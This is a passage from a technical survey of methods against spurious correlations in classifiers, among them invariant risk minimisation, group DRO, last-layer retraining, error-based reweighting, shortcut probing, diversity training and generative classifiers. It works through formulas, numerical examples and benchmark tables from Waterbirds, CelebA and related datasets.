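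A small example shows how IRM can fail below the threshold. Suppose two spurious features average 3 and 1 times the label in one training environment, and 1 and 3 times the label in the other, with equal noise. Their sum averages 4 times the label in both environments, so a predictor that uses it alongside the core features satisfies the IRM constraint. This predictor also has a lower training loss than one that uses only the core features, so IRM selects it. In a new environment where the features average −3 and −1 times the label, the sum averages −4 times the label and pushes predictions toward the wrong label. Including that environment in training would have ruled this predictor out.

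Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so it is above the threshold. A photograph may have many more spurious features than a dataset has sources.

More environments may not be enough for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features on inputs near the training data and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so distinguishing it from the ideal predictor would take exponentially many examples. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies about 97% of new inputs. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that gradient training would find it. The same argument applies to several later variants, including the penalty on differences in loss.

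### ERM and IRM on image benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods under the same conditions on DomainBed. When they chose settings by validation on the training sources, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best method, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, reached 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

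The average hides a large difference between Colored MNIST and the other six datasets. The table separates them, again with accuracy in percent.

| Validation data | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, ERM | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Test source | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

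The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of test environment, which is why they are higher than the 17.1% for ERM on the reversed set alone. IRM was far better than ERM on this dataset, but only when the researchers tuned it on labelled data from the test environment. Without such data, the correct penalty weight is hard to find because it lowers accuracy on the training environments.

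Defenders of IRM can reply that six of the seven datasets do not test what IRM is designed to handle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that Colored MNIST is the only one in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. The others mostly change how the images look, and Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts no clear winner for such shifts. Salaudeen and colleagues later found that most leading benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations, which supports this reply.

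Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated the problem. When people label photographs by looking at them, the image determines the label in much the same way across environments, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from a source other than the image, for example when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

Still, IRM has not done much better on more realistic shifts. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tissue images from a new hospital. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared published WILDS results for several methods, including IRM, and found that most specialised methods performed about as well as ERM.

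Better results may require measuring success and choosing models differently. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposed a related method that was competitive on average and had the highest accuracy in the worst environment. The researchers also got better results when they chose models by how closely they satisfied a conditional independence condition, instead of by validation accuracy.

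How the environments are defined can also matter. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of splitting another coloured-digit dataset into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either split, although a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly.

The clearest recent evidence for IRM comes from the 2026 text comparison *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, in which IRM consistently outperformed ERM on reversed shortcuts. The researchers created the shortcut correlations deliberately, so the results support the claim that IRM can help when a correlation reverses, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would help in ordinary use.

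### Causal features in tabular data

Tabular data allow a more direct test, because each column has a meaning and researchers can judge which columns are causes. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they compared models trained only on the features they selected as causes of the target with models trained on every feature.

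The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the original environment and in the new one, and they lost no more accuracy when moved to the new environment. Recent causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or selected features that worked no better. The findings held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causal.

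*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the tests did not meet the assumptions of the causal argument. Several of the supposedly causal features had a relation to the target that changed between environments, while some non-causal features had a stable one. A model using all the features could therefore benefit from the stable non-causal ones. On this view, the experiments do not settle whether truly invariant features would transfer better.

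The reply explains the result but does not help anyone choose features. A method that depends on finding the stable features has limited use if careful selection based on subject knowledge does not find them. Even a correct selection can lose accuracy under a mild shift, as in the earlier linear example with a noisy core measurement. Anchor regression has the same trade-off.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners might as well train the best model they can on all the features. That is reasonable advice for shifts like those in their 16 tasks, but not for a reversal like the one in Colored MNIST. Researchers are still working out which shifts it suits, for example in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

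## Reweighting examples and retraining the last layer

Researchers who know which feature is spurious can weaken its correlation with the label by reweighting the training examples. In Waterbirds, giving extra weight to the 240 birds whose background doesn't match their type makes the background less predictive of the label. Identifying which examples need extra weight is difficult because it usually requires group labels.

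### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. To train large networks this way, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each step draws an example with loss $\ell$ from some group $g$ and makes three updates:

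$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell.$$

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.5, and the first image drawn is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The update multiplies that group's weight by $e$, giving 0.68. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 leaves that group with 0.48 and the other three with 0.17 each, so the image's gradient counts 1.9 times as much as it would with equal weights. A second draw from the same group with the same loss would raise its weight to 0.71. A group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss and shrinks once other groups do worse.

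Group DRO is often not enough on its own. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct, even if the network memorised the rare groups' examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with early stopping or a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

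| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Strong regularisation stops the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty did not help a language model on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, but early stopping did, with group DRO reaching a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, against 66.0% for ERM.

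Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Fixed group weights did nearly as well as group DRO on images when the researchers also tuned regularisation for them. Without regularisation, the weights have less effect in large models as margins grow. Weighting groups equally gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, fixed weights gave 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while group DRO gave 77.7%. Adjusting the weights during training matters more when some groups are harder to fit than expected from their size.

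### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting, which needs them only for a small set:

1. Train a network on all the data with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that the network turns each input into a fixed list of features.
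3. Collect a small set with equal numbers from every group, preferably of examples that the network has not trained on.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set.

In a follow-up test, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the new layer is a logistic regression. The earlier linear example with a noisy core measurement shows why balancing helps. When the shortcut had a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature, the regression gave the shortcut a weight of 0.76 and the core measurement a weight of 0.16. In balanced data the correlation is zero, and the same regression gives the shortcut a weight of 0 and the core measurement a weight of 0.5.

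*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 49.7% to 88.3% on CelebA. The last layer can only combine features that the network already computes, so the frozen features must have contained enough information to identify the birds on either background. ERM's main failure was giving that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their own experiments, in which ERM networks had learned features of both the object and the background.

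But some of that information may come from pretraining. Le and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many objects on many backgrounds. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, retrained last layers on images with randomised shortcuts. For a pretrained network and bird photographs with two shortcuts, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four shortcuts, it gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. The tasks also differ in other ways, but the second network had evidently not learned features good enough to tell cats from dogs. Shah and colleagues' networks, which made no use of complex features, were also trained from scratch.

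Last-layer retraining can also fail when the network already classifies the balanced set correctly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had only eight training images in each of their smallest groups and reused training images for the balanced set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images in that set correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, they had 93 images per group, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before retraining. Retraining raised the mean of the four group accuracies on test data from 72.5% to 82.7%.

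Balancing by class alone is not a reliable substitute for group labels. When Le and colleagues retrained the last layer on a class-balanced set chosen by clustering, worst-group accuracy reached only 67.7% on CelebA and 75.5% on Waterbirds. A method called SELF does better by retraining on examples where the finished network and an early-stopped copy disagree. Its reported worst-group accuracy is 83.9% on CelebA and 93.0% on Waterbirds, with group labels used only to tune the settings.

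### Finding the groups from a model's mistakes

If a model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should be mostly exceptions to that shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this to infer which examples need more weight. They train a first model with regularised ERM, collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies, and train a second model with those examples upweighted by a factor $\lambda$:

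$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

If the first model used only the background, $E$ would contain exactly the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds. Upweighting them by a factor of 19 would leave the background with almost no information about the label, because waterbirds would have a total weight of 1,064 on land and 1,057 on water, and landbirds would have 3,498 on land and 3,496 on water.

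In practice, a first model that stops training too early also misclassifies ordinary examples, while one that trains too long makes no mistakes on the training data. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained fitted every exception, so its error set would be empty. Le and colleagues point out that methods based on mistakes therefore need careful early stopping or access to earlier checkpoints, and cannot directly repair a finished model that fits its training data.

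Nam and colleagues' *Learning from Failure* (2020) instead trains two networks at the same time and makes the first one deliberately biased. If $p$ is the probability that this network gives to the correct label, its loss is the generalised cross-entropy

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^a}{a},$$

whose gradient is $p^a$ times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With $a=0.7$, an example already at $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at $p=0.1$ keeps 20%. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, this makes the network concentrate on examples it already predicts well, which strengthens whatever it learned first.

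The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty,

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x)+\ell_{\text{second}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a gull on water and 0.05 for a gull on land, while the second network gives 0.8 and 0.5. The gull on water then gets a weight of 0.04, and the gull on land gets 0.81. The biased network affects the second one only through these weights, unlike in methods that combine the two networks' predictions. The approach assumes the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. If the core feature were easier, the biased network would learn it instead, and the weights would push the second network away from it.

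Neither method needs group labels for the training data, but both have settings that determine which examples get extra weight. In Just Train Twice, these settings are chosen using a small validation set with group labels. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) note in *ShortcutProbe* that methods that infer groups generally still need such labels to specify which bias to remove. When they tuned Just Train Twice without group labels, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.6%, lower than ERM's 45.6%.

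### Whether difficult examples are the right ones

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether choosing difficult examples makes models more robust. They scored every training example in ten datasets, kept a fraction of the data and trained a new model on it. One of their five scores, EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after training on 40% of the data.

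| Dataset | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

The hardest examples contained more exceptions to the shortcut, as expected, and helped on Waterbirds and MetaShift, a dataset of objects in different settings. They hurt on CelebA, where the easiest examples worked best. Label errors may be part of the reason, because difficulty scores also pick out mislabelled examples, and Delzer and Bender note that some of CelebA's labels are known to be inaccurate.

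Training on very small subsets of the hardest examples could give poor results, even though these examples had the weakest spurious correlation. Dharmasiri and colleagues then fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. On Waterbirds, choosing the hardest examples within each group led to lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. So a method can find the right groups and still choose unhelpful examples from them. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in some of the small subsets.

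By contrast, scores based on distances between pretrained features were barely related to whether an example in a realistic dataset was an exception. Using these scores to shrink a dataset is therefore less likely to strengthen the shortcut, but they are also of little use for finding the exceptions.

### Probing a trained model for shortcuts

ShortcutProbe looks for shortcuts in the features of a finished model. If a network calls both a gull on a lake and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", the features that the two images share are more likely to represent the lake than the bird. The method has three steps:

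1. Run the model on held-out examples, and for each class gather the ones that it correctly or wrongly assigns to that class.
2. Learn a few directions in feature space such that the part of each example's features along those directions is enough for the last layer to make the same prediction.
3. Retrain the last layer to classify the examples correctly from their full features while doing badly from the shortcut part alone.

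The last step minimises $\lambda L_{\text{full}}/L_{\text{shortcut}}$, where $L_{\text{full}}$ and $L_{\text{shortcut}}$ are the two losses. The held-out examples matter because the model makes few informative mistakes on training examples it has memorised. On a set of chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues found that the method worked best with six directions, the number of known spurious attributes in that dataset. But random directions also helped, so at least part of the gain does not depend on finding the actual shortcuts.

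Le and colleagues' method, PruSC, starts from clusters in the features instead. On CelebA, eight clusters matched gender slightly better than hair colour, the label the network was trained on. PruSC removes about half of the network's weights, chosen so that images of the same class from different clusters move closer together and images within a cluster move apart.

The table gives accuracies in percent from two comparisons, both using a pretrained ResNet-50. Scores can be compared within each set, but less reliably between the two, since even ERM's scores differ by several points.

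| Comparison | Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | ERM | None | 74.9 | 91.5 | 49.7 | 90.1 |
| | Group DRO | Training and validation | 87.0 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| | Last-layer retraining | Training and validation | 91.5 | 93.7 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| | PruSC | None | 82.5 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
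| Zheng and colleagues | ERM | None | 80.3 | 93.3 | 45.6 | 95.2 |
| | Just Train Twice | None | 86.7 | 93.3 | 40.6 | 88.6 |
| | Last-layer retraining | None | 90.3 | 95.0 | 72.2 | 92.9 |
| | ShortcutProbe | None | 90.8 | 95.0 | 83.4 | 91.4 |

Last-layer retraining without group labels looks much better on Waterbirds than on CelebA, probably because Zheng and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set. In Waterbirds, that set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so retraining on it counters the shortcut without group labels. CelebA's validation set has much the same correlation as its training set, so the gap between ShortcutProbe and last-layer retraining there is better evidence that probing helps.

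Alavi tested most of these methods in a third comparison. Last-layer retraining with group labels again did well, scoring 92.2% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice reached only 49.8% on CelebA. ShortcutProbe scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on CelebA, but did no better than ERM on two versions of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs against different backgrounds.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

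Most of these results come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender tested much smaller groups. In eight of their nine settings, they used 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and then tried to correct it with each method.

They included three methods that use explanations of the model's behaviour. P-ClArC removes the direction in feature space that represents the spurious feature, and RR-ClArC penalises the model's sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates edited images that change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. The table shows their results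 in percent, averaged over the nine settings. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

| Method | Mean of group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally did better and that CFKD was the most consistent, with the highest mean group accuracy in six of the nine settings. But it failed on one version of the tissue images, where last-layer retraining did best, and they could not find out why.

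The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The older methods ran under unfavourable conditions, since last-layer retraining had no fresh data and group DRO started from a network that had already memorised the exceptions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the older methods struggle with very little data than that CFKD is better in general.

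Choosing the settings was as hard as correcting the model. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. The problem was worst for methods with many settings, because a large search is likely to find a model that scores well by luck. Validation scores were consistently too high and were sometimes highest for the wrong settings.

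Inferring the missing group labels did not solve the problem. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influence a model's predictions. It worked well when the spurious feature was background brightness, but gave no usable labels when the feature was gender. In one set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that appeared in a few of them instead of by hospital. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand.

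### When there are several shortcuts

Most of these experiments measure robustness to a single known spurious feature, but real data can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that suppressing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. Its UrbanCars dataset links the type of car to both the background and a nearby object. When Alavi ran Just Train Twice on it, the method removed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

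Alavi explains this with a linear model in which the core feature and each shortcut independently agree with the label in some share $\rho$ of the training examples. Logistic regression gives each feature a strength of $s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. Training on edited images can randomise a shortcut, which removes it from the decision. Alavi calls such a shortcut covered. An input whose core feature is intact has the margin

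$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{uncovered, disagreeing}} s_j,$$

and the model is right when $M$ is positive. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 80%. Their strengths are then 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. The table shows the margins.

| Shortcuts that disagree with the label | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered |
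|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Watermark | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Background | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Covering the watermark makes the model fail on images where only the background is misleading, because the watermark no longer helps the core feature outweigh the background. The lowest margin still improves, from −2.1 to −0.7. Covering only the background makes the model correct on every group, because the core feature is stronger than the watermark. Alavi proved that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. Covering the watermark leaves the weight on the background unchanged, whereas in Khani and Liang's regression example, deleting one spurious feature raised the weight on the other.

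The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi added watermarks to a version of Waterbirds and fine-tuned a ResNet-50. Covering only the watermark reduced accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Covering only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, and covering both gave 98.2%.

Group labels are also less useful when there are several shortcuts, because each shortcut doubles the number of groups. In the experiment with cats and dogs, each of four shortcuts disagreed with the label in 5% of images, so the expected number of the 8,000 training images in which all four disagreed is 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with group DRO, 43.6% with last-layer retraining and 70.9% with all four shortcuts covered.

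Editing images has its own risk. An automatic validator has to check that each edit left the core feature alone, and it will sometimes accept an image in which the bird itself has changed. If $p$ is the share of examples in which the core feature agrees with the label, $R$ the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, the linear model stays correct on every group as long as the share of such bad edits is below

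$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}.$$

In the example above, the limit is 12.5% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. It can be far lower if a model fits noiseless training data perfectly. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although a weight penalty restored some tolerance. In the bird photographs with only the background covered, 5% of bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10% for this case, but accounting for the smaller number of waterbirds lowers it to 3%.

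Alavi's training method, PEEL, tests candidate image edits on a model and keeps those that change its output more than irrelevant edits do. It then checks a sample of the kept edits for damage to the core feature and retrains on the edited images. With exact edits, such as swapping the background behind a cut-out bird, PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, higher than last-layer retraining with group labels. Exact edits are possible only because the benchmarks' creators assembled the images from separate parts. When AI models proposed and made the edits, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.0% and 72.0%, and on CelebA the method did slightly worse than ERM. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background.

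## Architectures and objectives that separate core from spurious features

Reweighting changes how much each example counts, while other methods build the separation between core and spurious features into the model or its training objective. Instead of group labels, most of these methods use other information, such as a guess that the shortcut is visible in small patches of an image.

### Pairing the model with one that takes the shortcut

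A model gains little from learning the background if another model has already used it to explain the labels. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) applied this idea in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a limited model that can use only the shortcut, for instance because it sees only part of the input. They then freeze it and train the main model through a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1:

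$$p_y(x) = \frac{b_y(x)\,m_y(x)}{\sum_k b_k(x)\,m_k(x)}.$$

Here $b_y$ is the limited model's probability for label $y$ and $m_y$ is the main model's. Training minimises the cross-entropy of $p$, and the main model alone makes the test predictions.

The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has size $1-p_y$ instead of the usual $1-m_y$. For example, the limited model might see only the background and assign "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on water and 0.05 on land.

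| Image | Main model's probability | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on water, early in training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gull on land, early in training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Gull on water, later | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gull on land, later | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.68 |

Early in training, the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 56 on land contribute about the same total gradient, roughly 53 per group. Landbirds on each background contribute about 175, so the main model has almost nothing to learn from the background. But once the main model gives every bird's correct class a probability of 0.9, the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 38 and the 1,057 on water only 6. A main model that can see the background could then learn the shortcut in reverse, treating land as evidence for waterbirds.

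The method also depends on the limited model not learning the core feature. If it recognised some gulls by shape and gave the gull on land a probability of 0.8, that image's early gradient would fall from 0.95 to 0.2, and the main model would learn less about shape.

Clark and colleagues also tried a version that learns how much to rely on the limited model for each example. It gained 12 points on a visual question-answering dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

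Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) proposed a stricter condition in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. Their limited model has a small receptive field, which means that each of its features depends on a small patch of the image. It can recognise colours and textures but not the outline of a large object. The main network has to learn features that are statistically independent of the limited network's features. For a batch of $n$ images, the researchers measure dependence by

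$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of each pair of images in the main network's features, $L$ contains the same for the limited network, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The dependence is high when the same pairs are similar in both networks. Training alternates between the two networks, and both learn the task. The limited network is also trained to increase the dependence, so that it covers whatever the main network could get from small patches, and the main network is trained to reduce the dependence.

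Requiring full independence would be too strict. In the Waterbirds training set, the correct labels have a correlation of 0.87 with the background, so even a perfect bird classifier's output depends on the background. A very strong penalty would therefore discourage correct predictions. The penalty also discourages the use of core features found in small patches, such as a gull's plumage.

### Training models to disagree

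Using a limited model requires guessing about the shortcut. Another option is to train several models that fit the data in different ways and find out afterwards which one is right. Varying the random seed is not enough, because simplicity bias leads all the models to learn the same feature.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, added a penalty that pushes the models apart. All the models share a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features $h$, and each has its own small classifier $g_i$. For every pair of classifiers and every training example, the penalty is

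$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^\star(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h),$$

where $g^\star$ is the score of the classifier's top label. The gradient shows which features would change that score, so the product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features. Two linear classifiers that both put weights of 0.2 on the bird and 0.8 on the background have a penalty of $0.04+0.64=0.68$. If one uses only the bird and the other only the background, the penalty is zero. The ordinary loss makes all the classifiers agree on the training examples, and the penalty makes their predictions diverge as inputs move away from those examples.

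The experiment used collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label during training. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) of any model in the collection when only one of the four pictures predicted the label at test time. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
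| 32 models, spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| 32 models, gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 models, gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Without the penalty, every model used only the digit. With it, individual models specialised, and each typically did well on one of the four tests.

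Because the models specialise in this way, choosing one differs from averaging them all. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes around a roughly correct answer. Here the aim is for at least one model to use the core feature, even if the others are entirely wrong. If a shape model gives a gull on land a 90% probability of being a waterbird and a background model gives it 10%, their average is 50%.

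Effects were smaller on photographs. BAR is a dataset of six human activities that appear in unusual settings at test time, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. The table gives accuracy in percent for collections of 64 models. The PACS figures are averages over that dataset's four test styles.

| Dataset | Gradient penalty | Typical single model | Average of all | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
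| BAR | No | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| BAR | Yes | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS | No | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS | Yes | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because the researchers picked the best model by its test accuracy. A more varied set of models also tends to contain a better best model, even if the variation is random. To check for this, they used the best models on the PACS art paintings to detect horses and people in another dataset. The models trained with the penalty had an AUC of 0.797, against 0.746 without it, so the advantage was probably real. Choosing the number of models is also difficult. With too few, one model may mix core and spurious features, and with too many, several models may each learn only part of the core rule.

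*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) needs only two classifier heads on a shared network, along with unlabelled examples from the new distribution. Both heads learn the labelled training data. On the unlabelled data, the method minimises the mutual information between their predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$:

$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

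Mutual information is the number of bits that one head's prediction provides about the other's. Another term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to the expected mix, so that a head cannot satisfy the objective by predicting the same label for every input.

In the simplified Waterbirds data without exceptions, four rules fit the training set. If the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of bird and background equally often, the mutual information between two heads is:

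| Rules that the two heads use | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|
| Background and background | 1.00 |
| Shape and "both must indicate water" | 0.31 |
| "Both must indicate water" and "either may" | 0.12 |
| Shape and background | 0 |

Shape and background are the only pair with a value of zero, so minimising that value separates the core rule from the shortcut, but doesn't show which is which. With two possible labels, exactly one head is right whenever the two disagree, so labelling a few of those images shows which head uses the core rule. If the shape head is right on 90% of the disagreements, it will match at least three of five labels 99% of the time.

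The unlabelled images have to include cases where shape and background conflict. If shape and background are perfectly correlated in these images, as they are in the training data, the two useful rules agree on every image, and the penalty can only separate the heads by making at least one of them worse. With more than one shortcut, the two heads may each learn a different shortcut and leave the core feature unused.

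### Modelling the whole input

All the classifiers so far are discriminative: they learn the probability of a label given an input, and can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the label well. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

To assign a high probability to pictures of waterbirds, the model has to represent the birds as well as the water. Suppose a picture shows a gull on land, and the gull's pixels are 1,000 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, a land background is about 19 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird, and landbirds are 3.3 times as common. If bird and background are independent given the label, the land background lowers the model's odds for "waterbird", but they are still $1{,}000/(19\times3.3)$,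 or about 16 to 1.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this with modern generative models. For images they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture. The classification procedure is:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Have the model predict that noise once for each candidate label.
3. Repeat with many noise samples and choose the label with the lowest average prediction error.

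The text classifier was a language model trained on passages that each began with a marker for their label. Its prediction for a new passage was the label whose marker gave the words the highest probability.

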